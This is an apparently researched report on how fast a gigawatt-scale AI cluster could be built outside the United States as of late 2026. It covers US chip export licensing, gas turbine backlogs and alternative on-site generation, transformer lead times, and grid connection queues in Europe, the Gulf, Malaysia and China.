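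The allowance in this example is realistic. According to press reports in May 2025, the planned limit for the UAE was 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for US companies operating there. At that rate, the US companies could have filled a gigawatt of capacity in about 15 months, while G42 would have needed five years. The 35,000 chips that G42 was first allowed would fill only about 70 MW.

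Four or five years is too long to catch up with the frontier. Computing capacity at the largest site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it more than a hundredfold in four years. An allowance counted in chips becomes more valuable as chips improve, but much more slowly. The July rule matters so much because it doesn't cap the number of chips approved buyers can get, which leaves Nvidia's allocation as the main limit on their supply.

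### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules for everyone else with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November. The rule is mainly a response to Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries.

Its first requirement applies to data centers anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence. BIS decides case by case. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The recommendation systems of online shops and social networks are exempt.

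The threshold is low. Another law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of a frontier-scale cluster. It equals about 300 of the GB200 chips at Colossus 2, or just over four racks. Sites networked to operate as one are counted together, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's workload across several buildings.

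Under the second requirement, chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company with a site in Malaysia can therefore ship chips as soon as Nvidia delivers them, while a Malaysian or Singaporean company with a neighbouring site must first apply for a licence.

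The BIS rule also made it harder for chip designers in countries subject to the licence requirement to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, so a company there can't easily avoid needing a licence for Nvidia chips by ordering its own design from TSMC. The rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule almost two years after BIS published it.

A builder's position in December 2026 depends on both the site and the owner.

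| Site | Owner of the cluster | Licence for GB300-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Europe, Japan | Any company without a Chinese parent | Not needed, unless Chinese customers get more than the threshold |
| UAE | Government agencies and listed companies | Not needed; G42 and Core42 only until 6 April 2027 |
| UAE | Others | Needed, or approval to join the list |
| Saudi Arabia | Any | Needed |
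| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | US companies | Not needed, with monthly reports |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Others | Needed |
| Anywhere | Companies with headquarters or a parent in China | Needed, and very unlikely |

These rules may not last. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington issued, dropped or replaced a major rule or draft on chip exports about every four months, so anyone planning a two-year project should expect several changes before it is finished. The government departments involved have changed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Lawmakers in both parties want to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, although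 one of Hancock's interviewees points out that the executive branch decides on licences and Congress has little direct power over them.

### China: approved but not delivered

Importing advanced chips into China requires consent from two governments. Until January 2026, US policy was to presume denial of any application to export them there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then agreed to consider, case by case, some older chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, is below both limits. The GB300 is far above both.

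By May 2026 the US government had approved exports of 879,868 such chips, but listed them as not shipped. If all were H200s, they would provide about 880,000 H100e, close to a frontier-scale cluster. At the first Colossus's power use per chip, they would need about 1.2 GW of IT power. Colossus 2 uses slightly more power and delivers two-thirds more computing.

The approved chips are split among several buyers, so no single company could have built such a cluster with its share. Much of the obstruction came from Beijing. In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s were not allowed into the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and it has reason to fear that Washington could cut off supplies again.

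H200 orders for China have no predictable lead time, because neither ordering early nor having a US licence ensures delivery. Until November, Chinese companies could avoid both governments' restrictions by renting newer chips in Malaysia or elsewhere. Under the new rule, renting more than a few racks this way also requires a US licence.

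## Generating power on site: gas turbines and their substitutes

How long a builder waits for on-site power depends mainly on which machines it will accept. A large gas turbine ordered today would probably arrive in 2031 or later, whereas all the chips for a cluster could arrive within about two years. Yet xAI put about 1.3 GW of gas generation in place for Colossus 2 in roughly a year, because it used small mobile machines and rented many of them.

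### Why builders generate their own power

Generating power "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the connection, lets the computers start before the utility finishes its lines and substations. US developers do this to avoid waiting for the grid, according to *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026). They also choose simpler power plants, which take less time to build.

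A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot, expanding gases to spin a generator. A simple-cycle plant lets the exhaust escape and turns a little under 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine and reaches about 60%, but the steam equipment can add a year or more to construction.

Burning extra gas in a simple-cycle plant costs less than waiting for a combined-cycle plant. A cluster with 1 GW of IT power needs at least 1.2 GW of facility power, or about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year. To supply that, a simple-cycle plant at 38% efficiency would burn about 10 terawatt-hours more gas each year than a combined-cycle plant. At $12 per million British thermal units, a plausible price for gas that arrives by ship, the extra fuel would cost about $415 million a year, which is about what Anthropic pays for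 ten days' use of the two Colossus sites.

Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said in June that customers would pay extra for faster delivery because speed currently mattered more than efficiency (S&P Global, *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand*, 2026).

### What they can buy

Heavy-duty turbines are the large machines that utilities use. Aeroderivative turbines are smaller and based on aircraft engines, and some are mounted on trailers. Piston engines burn gas in cylinders, much as a truck engine burns diesel. Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Solar panels need no fuel but must charge enough batteries to last the night.

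The waits and costs below are approximate, and gas equipment prices have risen quickly this year.

| Option | Size of one unit | Wait for a new order | Installed cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine | 80–570 MW | 3–6 years; sometimes 1–2 from smaller makers | $1,000–1,500 simple-cycle; $2,500–3,000 combined-cycle |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 1½–3 years; months if rented | $1,200–2,000 |
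| Piston engine | 2–20 MW | 1–2 years | $1,300–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | About 0.3 MW | Several months for the first 50–100 MW | $3,000–5,000 |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | 2–3 years at gigawatt scale | About $6,000 per kilowatt of constant supply |

*The Great Power Up*, a report on US electricity demand by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes piston engines as scarce too, so they are no longer an easy way around the turbine shortage. Fuel cells have the shortest lead times, but few companies make them in quantity. The largest supplier, Bloom Energy, planned to reach 2 GW of output a year by the end of 2026. One frontier-scale cluster would take more than half of a year's production at that rate.

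The best test of solar power at this scale is in Abu Dhabi. State-owned Masdar announced in January 2025 that it would combine 5.2 GW of panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW day and night. It put the cost at about $6 billion and planned to finish in 2027. A frontier-scale cluster would need about a fifth more panels and batteries. That is feasible in a desert, but in northern Europe winter output is so low that the site would still need gas or the grid. Reuters' *US-Driven Gas Turbine Crunch May Speed Global Clean Power Uptake* (2026) suggests that the turbine shortage may push other countries towards cleaner sources sooner.

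### Spare machines

A site without a grid connection needs spare generators to keep running when one fails or needs maintenance, and the number of spares depends heavily on the size of each generator. If each generator is out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others, then with *n* installed, the chance that exactly *k* are out is C(*n*, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* generators from *n*. Adding up the probabilities for every *k* that leaves too few generators running gives the share of time that the site is short of power.

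For a 1,200 MW load, the three fleets below would each fall short for roughly ten hours a year.

| Machine | Needed to carry the load | Installed | Extra capacity | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW turbine | 3 | 5 | 67% | 10 |
| 35 MW turbine | 35 | 42 | 23% | 9 |
| 10 MW engine | 120 | 135 | 13% | 11 |

Small machines save time, and they also save money on spares. Machine failures are not independent, since a loss of gas pressure would stop every machine at once. But owners can spread out planned maintenance, and even a modest grid connection reduces the need for spares.

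### From reservation to first power

A buyer usually starts with a slot reservation, a deposit that holds a place in the maker's production schedule. The reservation becomes a firm order once the two sides agree on the model, price and delivery terms. At Siemens Energy, going from reservation to order takes six to twelve months on average. GE Vernova, the American company with the largest order book, turned 10 GW of reservations into orders in the second quarter of 2026 and had 63 GW of reservations left. At that pace, converting the rest would take about a year and a half.

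The maker then has to obtain castings, forgings and blades from specialist suppliers before it can assemble and test the machine. Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said in an interview that the bottleneck was the whole supply chain (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the buyer lays foundations and brings in a gas pipe. It also needs transformers, which have their own queue. A trailer-mounted turbine can produce power within weeks of arrival, but a large simple-cycle unit typically takes several months and a combined-cycle plant a year or more. First power therefore comes later than the quoted delivery date.

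### How long the queue is

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate the gas turbine market, according to POWER Magazine. Their published backlogs aren't directly comparable, because some include reservations and others include only firm orders. The table shows the position in mid-2026, based on Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026), Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026) and the two S&P Global articles.

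| Maker | Firm orders | Orders and reservations | Output | Delivery of a new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 116 GW | 20 GW a year from the third quarter | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 90–100 GW expected by end of September | 15–16 GW this year | 2029–2031 |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of large machines | – | Doubling from the 2024 level | 2031–2034 |

GE Vernova's 116 GW looks much larger than Siemens Energy's 69 GW, but Siemens Energy has more firm orders.

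Siemens Energy has given different waiting times. *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (Womack, 2026) reports that in April a US sales executive said production was sold out and the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031. In June the company said it was booked out until its 2028 financial year, with places in 2029 and 2030 filling quickly. In August its chief executive put the wait at about three years. The shorter wait may apply mainly to medium-sized turbines, because the company has added capacity for those.

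GE Vernova publishes enough data to estimate when a new order would reach the front of its queue. It plans to make 20 GW of gas turbines a year from late 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The cumulative totals below assume that output stays at 24 GW in 2029 and at 30 GW in 2031.

| Period | Output (GW) | Total since July 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2026 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 20 | 30 |
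| 2028 | 24 | 54 |
| 2029 | 24 | 78 |
| 2030 | 30 | 108 |
| 2031 | 30 | 138 |

Filling the 116 GW under contract at the end of June would take all production until the end of 2030, plus about three months of 2031 for the last 8 GW. A buyer joining the queue in July 2026 would therefore get its turbines around April 2031, nearly five years later.

*AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's queue has since grown to 122 GW, after the company signed 11 GW of orders and reservations in the third quarter and shipped 5 GW. On the same assumptions, a buyer who joined at the end of September would be served in August 2031. The company expects the queue to reach at least 130 GW by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), which would move the date to January 2032. GE Vernova sold its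 first places for 2032 during the third quarter, so the estimate is close to what it is offering customers.

The queue is growing more slowly, however. GE Vernova signed 20 GW in the second quarter and just over half that in the third, and its chief executive acknowledged the slowdown to investors, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (2026). Prices have not yet eased, and the company expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. Siemens Energy had record results in the financial year that ended in September, and its profit margin more than doubled to 12.4%, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

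Fewer new orders would shorten the wait only if the factories still expanded. An analyst whom Jaffe cites expects GE Vernova's 30 GW target to depend on firm demand. If output stayed at 20 GW a year, the 122 GW would take until late 2032 to build.

Turbine makers have reason to be careful about expanding. As recently as 2022 and 2023, customers were telling them that gas turbines had no future, according to POWER Magazine's *Gas Power’s Boom Sparks a Turbine Supply Crunch*. Ross points out in *Meeting the Moment* that makers must plan factories years ahead for an AI industry that changes every 18 months. Luckow expects them to raise annual capacity by only about 30% by 2030.

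### Why some buyers wait much less

Dividing a manufacturer's backlog by its annual output can overstate the wait for a turbine, because many customers have chosen late delivery dates for projects that aren't ready. In July, GE Vernova had enough business to fill its factories into 2031 but had sold only a little more than half of that year's output. Some earlier production slots were probably still open, and a buyer ready to pay and install immediately could ask for one.

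A buyer can also take over someone else's place in the turbine queue. Data center companies will pay a great deal for the reservations that utilities and power developers made in 2024 or 2025. If the developer builds the plant and sells the electricity to the data center, the data center's owner does not have to join the queue.

Smaller makers can often deliver sooner. Italy's Ansaldo Energia will supply eight turbines of about 80 MW each to a data center power project in Texas, with the first due in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). In October 2025, South Korea's Doosan Enerbility agreed to supply two 380 MW turbines to an American technology company by the end of 2026, a wait of about 14 months. These makers have much less capacity than the big three, so their early delivery slots may soon be taken.

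Small turbines are the other way to save time. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative units in the second quarter of 2026. The 42 machines in the example above equal about two-thirds of that, so a single frontier-scale cluster is a very large customer even in this market. Rented and refurbished units avoid the factory queue, but their supply is limited.

Manufacturers' confirmed delivery dates are fairly dependable. An industry consultant told the American Public Power Association that manufacturers were very likely to meet their promised dates because they had already extended them to allow for supply problems.

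### Buyers outside the United States

No government rations gas turbines the way the US government rations AI chips, and much of the production is outside the United States. GE Vernova builds large turbines in South Carolina and in Belfort, France. Siemens Energy's main factory is in Berlin, and Mitsubishi's is in Takasago, Japan. Two new plants in Oman, with a combined output of 2.6 GW, will use Siemens Energy turbines made in Germany.

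Electrical frequency also divides the market. The US grid runs at 60 hertz, while Europe, China, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates use 50. A large turbine turns at a fixed speed that matches its grid, so a machine built for Texas can't simply go to Abu Dhabi. Smaller turbines usually have a gearbox and can serve either frequency. Saudi Arabia uses 60 hertz, so it competes with American buyers for the same large models.

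Foreign customers already have many places in the queue for turbines. GE Vernova expects more of its 50-hertz reservations to become firm orders in the last quarter of 2026, which it expects to lower the average price per kilowatt. American data centers are paying the highest prices, so a foreign utility that reserved early may have better terms than a new buyer could get.

The Gulf is in the strongest position to get turbines. Cavada says that Saudi Arabia has ordered more gas turbines than any country except the United States. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 seems to have sped up orders in the region, although governments there are now contracting for delivery after 2030. Luckow expects the Middle East's gas capacity to grow from 385 GW in 2025 to 530 GW in 2035, or about 14.5 GW a year. A 1.2 GW cluster would use about one month of those additions. A Gulf government could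 therefore power a cluster by redirecting turbines that its utilities have already ordered, if it was willing to burn oil in older plants for longer.

Gas turbines are rated at an air temperature of 15°C, and at 45°C they typically lose about a fifth of their output unless the plant cools the incoming air. Without cooling, the fleet of 42 small turbines would need about ten more to carry the same load on a summer afternoon there.

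South-East Asian buyers have had less success. Argus' *Philippines, Vietnam face gas turbine shortage* (2025) describes delays to gas projects in both countries and delivery times of up to seven or eight years. Siemens Energy's chief executive says demand from US data centers has led other customers to postpone decisions. Europe has turbine factories but few recent orders, which Cavada attributes to uncertain regulation and poor returns. Germany planned to tender for 9 GW of new generating capacity in late 2026, and the winners will be looking for turbines at the same time as any large data center there.

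### What Chinese makers can supply

China is the third-largest source of demand. Luckow expects its gas fleet to grow from 164 GW to 270 GW between 2025 and 2035, entirely through large combined-cycle plants. Chinese companies build most of the equipment domestically, but their largest turbines have generally relied on designs and key parts from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi or Ansaldo.

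Chinese manufacturers' own turbine designs are newer and mostly smaller. Dongfang Electric's G50, a 50 MW turbine, entered commercial service in 2023, and a state-backed programme first fired a 300 MW prototype in 2024. A builder in China could run a cluster on several dozen G50s, but would have little reason to if grid power were cheaper.

Builders outside China who can't get Western turbines may be able to buy Chinese ones, but these have a short operating record and few trained technicians outside China. Chinese companies also assemble mobile units around Western turbines, which are subject to the same shortages. Chinese piston engines, batteries and solar panels are likely to be more useful to a foreign builder in the next two years, because factories already make them in large numbers.

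### Do the backlogs rule out a fast build?

Both Memphis sites started on bridging power instead of waiting for a new heavy-duty turbine. Bridging power is temporary generation that runs a site until its permanent supply is ready. A modest grid supply can serve the same purpose, as the existing substation did at Stargate Abilene.

The Memphis sites are weaker evidence of what a builder abroad could do in 2027. xAI signed its contracts before the latest price rises and took up most of its main rental supplier's order book. Many rental fleets of such turbines developed to serve American oil and gas fields, so a builder who wants to move dozens of machines overseas must outbid closer customers. No site outside the United States has yet run at this scale on temporary generation.

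A builder on the coast could also rent ships fitted with generators from Karpowership, a Turkish company. The largest can produce about 470 MW. Three ships of that size could run a frontier-scale cluster, but most of the fleet is smaller and already supplies national grids.

Bridging power also needs fuel. A 1.2 GW simple-cycle plant burns about seven million cubic metres of gas a day, and a new pipeline to carry that much can take longer to build than the turbines take to arrive. The Gulf states and parts of Malaysia have gas near industrial sites. A European builder would need a site near a major pipeline or import terminal and permission to burn that much gas.

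A builder outside the United States that starts in December 2026 with gas already at the site could plausibly have a gigawatt running in 12 to 18 months if it can rent most of the machines or take over existing orders. If it must order new small turbines and engines, two to three years is more realistic. Only a builder that insists on new heavy-duty turbines from the largest makers faces a wait of about five years, and it can run smaller machines in the meantime if it can afford both.

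## Connecting to the grid: transformers, substations and queues

Temporary turbines can get a cluster running, but few owners want to depend on them for long. Most data center operators prefer a grid connection, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A gigawatt connection probably takes one to three years where nearby lines have spare capacity, but it takes seven to ten in Europe's busiest data center cities. Transformers and switchgear account for the first two or three years of a long wait, and building new lines and queuing behind other applicants account for the rest.

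### From application to live substation

A site that draws a gigawatt needs too much power for the local network that serves homes and factories, so it has to connect directly to the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry power between regions. One company, the transmission operator, usually runs all of these lines in an area, so a builder who dislikes its terms can avoid them only by building in another area.

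The developer applies to the grid operator for a connection, giving a location, a maximum load and a schedule for reaching it, usually with a deposit and proof of rights to the land. The operator's engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the network and check whether any line would overload, or the voltage would drop too far, at peak demand with one major line or transformer out of service. An AI cluster needs extra checks because its load can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

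If the network passes the operator's assessment, the operator offers a connection date and a price. Otherwise, the offer depends on reinforcing the network first. Once the lines and the substation are ready, the operator tests the protection equipment, switches on the transformers one at a time and lets the load rise in stages.

| Step | Who controls it | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer, though the operator can reject an incomplete one | 1–3 months |
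| System study | The transmission operator | 3–12 months, longer if many apply at once |
| Offer and acceptance | The operator, under the regulator's rules, then the developer | 1–6 months |
| Line reinforcement | The operator, planning authorities and landowners | From nothing to 7 years or more |
| Substation | The operator, or the developer's contractor where rules allow | 2–3 years, mostly waiting for transformers |
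| Energising | The operator | 1–3 months |

Most of these times are approximate, but the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives firmer estimates for reinforcing the grid. Sensors that let a line carry more current in cool or windy weather take one to two years to install and add 20–30% to its capacity. Replacing the wires takes three to four years and adds 50–100%. Raising the line's voltage takes four to seven years, and a new high-voltage line takes at least seven. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures are hindering the development* reports that procurement times for transformers and cables had almost doubled in four years, which adds to the wait.

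Suppose a site needs no grid reinforcement, the study and offer take 9 months, the transformers arrive 30 months after the order, and installation and testing take 6 months. A builder who waits for the offer before ordering transformers gets power after 45 months, but ordering them on the day of the application cuts this to 36. If the site needs a new line that takes seven years from the offer, the total is at least 93 months, and faster transformer delivery would not shorten it.

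Ordering early is risky because the connection offer may specify a different voltage. Developers increasingly take that risk. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that they now order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval.

### What a large power transformer does

A power transformer has two coils of copper wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which produces a current in the second. The ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the numbers of turns, so lowering 400 kilovolts (kV) to 33 kV takes about twelve times as many turns on the first coil as on the second.

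Grids use high voltages because a higher voltage carries the same power with less current. In a standard three-wire system, the current in each wire is at least P ÷ (√3 × V), where P is the power and V the voltage. A cluster with 1,200 MW of facility power would draw about 1,730 amperes at 400 kV and 21,000 at 33 kV. Heat loss rises with the square of the current, so the same wire would lose almost 150 times as much energy at the lower voltage. The transformers therefore have to be close to the data halls.

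Makers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and a cluster's load in MVA is slightly higher than its load in megawatts. A 1,200 MW cluster needs about 1,260 MVA. Six 300 MVA units would be a reasonable choice, because five could carry the whole load if the sixth were out of service. Around 500 smaller transformers beside the data halls would then lower the voltage again.

Large transformers differ from one site to the next. Each must suit the voltages on both sides, the operator's limits on short-circuit current and the local climate, and be light enough for the roads and bridges on its route. A 300 MVA transformer can weigh more than 200 tonnes. Transformers, like large turbines, must also match the grid's frequency, so a European builder can't simply buy a cancelled American order.

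A transformer's core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, an alloy whose crystals line up so that it magnetises easily. Only a limited number of mills make the best grades. Workers wind much of the copper by hand, a skill that takes years to learn. The factory then dries the insulation, fills the tank with oil and tests the unit in a test bay at voltages far above the normal level. If a unit fails, workers may have to take it apart again. Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times* lists core steel, skilled labour and test bays as the limits on output of the largest units.

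Wood Mackenzie and the IEA agree that buyers want more transformers than factories can make. Steel prices alone do not explain the shortage. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* reported that the price of core steel had fallen by 60–70% while transformer prices were still rising. The IEA includes core steel among the materials whose prices have risen, probably because it compares different years.

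### Lead times then and now

Large transformers now take two to three times as long to arrive as they did before 2021. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average US lead time at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. The company's survey in the second quarter of 2025, reported by POWER Magazine, found lead times of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for the units that connect power stations to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

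Lead times in Europe are similar. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* covers the same research in more detail, including most of the recent figures below. The earlier figures for breakers and gas-insulated switchgear come from Virtue Market Research, a weaker source.

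| Equipment | Before the shortage | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 12–18 months | 2–3 years; sometimes 3–6 for the largest |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | 6–9 months | 1–3 years |
| High-voltage gas-insulated switchgear | 9–14 months | 18–24 months |
| Standard medium-voltage switchgear | – | 6–7 months |

A circuit breaker cuts the current when there is a fault, and switchgear is the set of breakers and switches that directs power within a substation. Gas-insulated switchgear takes up much less land than the open-air kind. Virtue Market Research estimates breaker lead times at 12–18 months, while Rystad estimates two to three years. If a builder orders only the transformers early, the breakers may arrive last.

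Forecasters disagree about whether shortages will ease. Rystad finds that prices and lead times largely stopped rising over the past year and expects the longest waits to shorten within twelve months. Factories are adding almost 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of annual capacity in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers think US supply could fall well behind demand as early as 2027 and become acutely short by 2030. Both forecasts could be right, since supply can improve globally while falling short in the United States. But if American buyers then import more, buyers elsewhere will wait longer too.

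A frontier-scale cluster is better placed than most buyers because it needs so few of these transformers. World production capacity is about 4,700 GVA a year, and the six units above total 1.8 GVA. At the recent European price for smaller units, $30,000–35,000 per MVA, all six would cost about $60 million, less than 0.2% of the cost of the cluster. The owner could pay double for an earlier place in the queue with little effect on the total cost. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Trapnell that data center developers already pay a premium for speed and that utilities have to outbid them.

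### Whether Asian makers deliver faster

Some Chinese makers deliver transformers faster. JSHP Transformer has reportedly delivered medium-sized distribution units to American customers in six months and large 765 kV units in a year, when some European and American factories were quoting three to six years. In the earlier example, a 12-month transformer ordered on the day of the application would cut the wait for power from 36 months to 18, if the breakers and the rest of the substation were ready.

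One company's best delivery times don't establish an average, and a builder may not be allowed to use the equipment. Where the transmission operator owns the substation, it normally buys only from makers it has approved, and approving a new one can take months. Some Western governments also worry about Chinese equipment at critical points in the grid. Gulf and South-East Asian utilities have bought from Chinese makers for years and are less concerned.

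South Korean makers face less political resistance, but American utilities have bought much of their output, and their order books also stretch years ahead. There is little evidence that a new customer would get a Korean transformer much sooner than a European one. Even so, European buyers are turning to suppliers outside Europe, which now provide about 42% of Europe's power transformer imports. Since 2015, imports from South Korea have roughly doubled and those from Turkey have grown almost eightfold.

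### Connection times in Europe

The longest documented waits for a grid connection are in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, where most of Europe's data centers are. The IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025) reports that waits average seven to ten years in these five cities and range from two to ten years across the European Union. *Easing Data Centre Integration in Europe* (Kuneman, June 2026) still put the longest queues at seven to ten years. Some sites have faced waits of 13 years, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember reported by Tech Monitor.

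Other published figures are lower because they cover whole countries or continents. *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* (Hale, 2026) reports waits of up to six years in Europe. BCG's *Mind the Queue* collects estimates of up to seven years in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. An Amazon executive quoted by ITPro said that the company wants to expand within two years but that connections can take up to seven.

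According to Ember's *Grids for data centres*, data centers consumed between 33% and 42% of all electricity in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt in 2023, and almost 80% in Dublin. Ember found that grid operators in the Netherlands and Frankfurt had in effect banned new data centers until at least 2030. But France's grid is relatively unconstrained, so the average for the five cities may overstate the wait around Paris.

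Grid connection rules can change quickly. Ember expected Dublin's freeze on new connections to last until 2028, but it ended in December 2025. Under the new terms, a developer must install enough on-site generation to equal its full grid connection, build away from congested areas, and invest in enough Irish renewables to match 80% of its yearly demand (The Next Web, 2026). A gigawatt cluster in Ireland would therefore still need a gigawatt of its own generators.

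Connections are faster where grid operators built ahead of demand. Denmark's grid operator was already building high-voltage substations for expected data centers in 2017, though parts of its network are now filling up. Norway's operator is planning for data center demand to triple between 2022 and 2030. Ember ranks the Nordic grids among the least congested in Europe, so a well-chosen Nordic site could plausibly connect in two to four years. A connection in Italy takes about three years, according to Reuters' *Poor grid planning could shift Europe's data centre geography, report says* (2025).

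Spain and Portugal attract developers with cheap solar power and land, but getting a grid connection may still be slow. The law firm Slaughter and May's guide *Power and Place* identifies access to power as the greatest constraint in all seven countries it covers, including these two. Paczyzak's newsletter piece *Grids (and data centers)* singles out Spain and Poland for their lack of spare capacity in local networks. A gigawatt site would instead connect to the transmission network, which may have more. It would also have more than twice the combined capacity of all Spain's data centers at the end of 2025, which was 439 MW.

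Grids with short queues also fill up as developers move to them. Belgium planned well for data centers, but its grid operators soon raised concerns about a surge of applications, apparently from companies that had given up on the Netherlands and Germany. A builder who chooses a country for its short queue should apply early.

### The Gulf, Malaysia and China

A Gulf government that wants a cluster can tell its own utility to connect it first, whereas European grid operators must generally treat applicants equally. In Abu Dhabi, one state-controlled company plans and buys the power and another runs the lines. In Saudi Arabia, the state-controlled Saudi Electricity Company does most of this work. These companies don't publish waiting times for gigawatt customers, but the main limit is probably construction. Contracts for a new 400 kV substation in the region usually allow two to three years.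 The state owns much of the land, which makes it easier to route lines.

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, offers data centers a "green lane" that it says cuts connection time from three or four years to about one. The utility designed the scheme for sites much smaller than a gigawatt, so a frontier-scale cluster would probably take longer.

The Chinese state controls the country's power grid, and China has the world's largest transformer industry. State Grid serves more than a billion people, and a second state company covers the far south. Since 2009, Chinese rules have required utilities to present a supply plan within 45 working days to high-voltage customers that need two separate feeds. The same stage can take a European operator a year or more.

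Chinese construction is fast as well. In August 2023, State Grid began work on a line of about 2,300 km from Hami, in the Xinjiang desert, to Chongqing. The line, which can carry 8 GW, started operating in June 2025. That is less than two years, although planning and approval took longer. The IEA's figure for a new high-voltage line is at least seven years, including permits. The central government also steers large data centers towards western and northern regions with spare power, so a favoured project rarely has to connect to a crowded city grid. One to two years is a reasonable estimate for such a site.

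| Place | Likely time for a gigawatt connection | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Dublin | 7–10 years | Good; several published estimates |
| Italy | About 3 years | Moderate; mostly smaller sites |
| Nordic countries | 2–4 years | Moderate; inferred from low congestion |
| Spain and Portugal | 3–5 years | Weak; depends heavily on the site |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | 2–3 years | Weak; inferred from construction times |
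| Malaysia | 1–3 years | Moderate; the utility's own figure for smaller sites |
| China | 1–2 years | Weak; inferred from rules and construction times |

### Do queue reforms help?

More than 2,500 GW of power plants, batteries and large consumers are stuck in grid queues worldwide, according to the IEA. Many of these projects will never be built. Applying costs little compared with building, so developers request power at several sites and keep whichever gets the best connection date. In Poland, Italy, Denmark and Finland, data center applications exceed each country's peak demand, according to paczyzak's *Solving data center grid connection*. Most grid operators used to process applications in the order they arrived, which let speculative projects delay serious ones.

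Britain has gone furthest in reforming its connection queue. Its system operator spent 2025 reordering the queue to favour projects that were ready to build and fitted national energy plans. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that the queue shrank from more than 700 GW to 283 GW. Most of the projects that lost a fixed connection date had opted out of a firm offer.

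Shortening the queue has not yet led to earlier connections. The operator had promised protected dates to 340 of the most advanced projects, but the regulator, Ofgem, reported in February 2026 that the date or connection point would change for 210 of them. The reform quickly removed projects that existed only on paper, but the remaining projects still need substations and lines.

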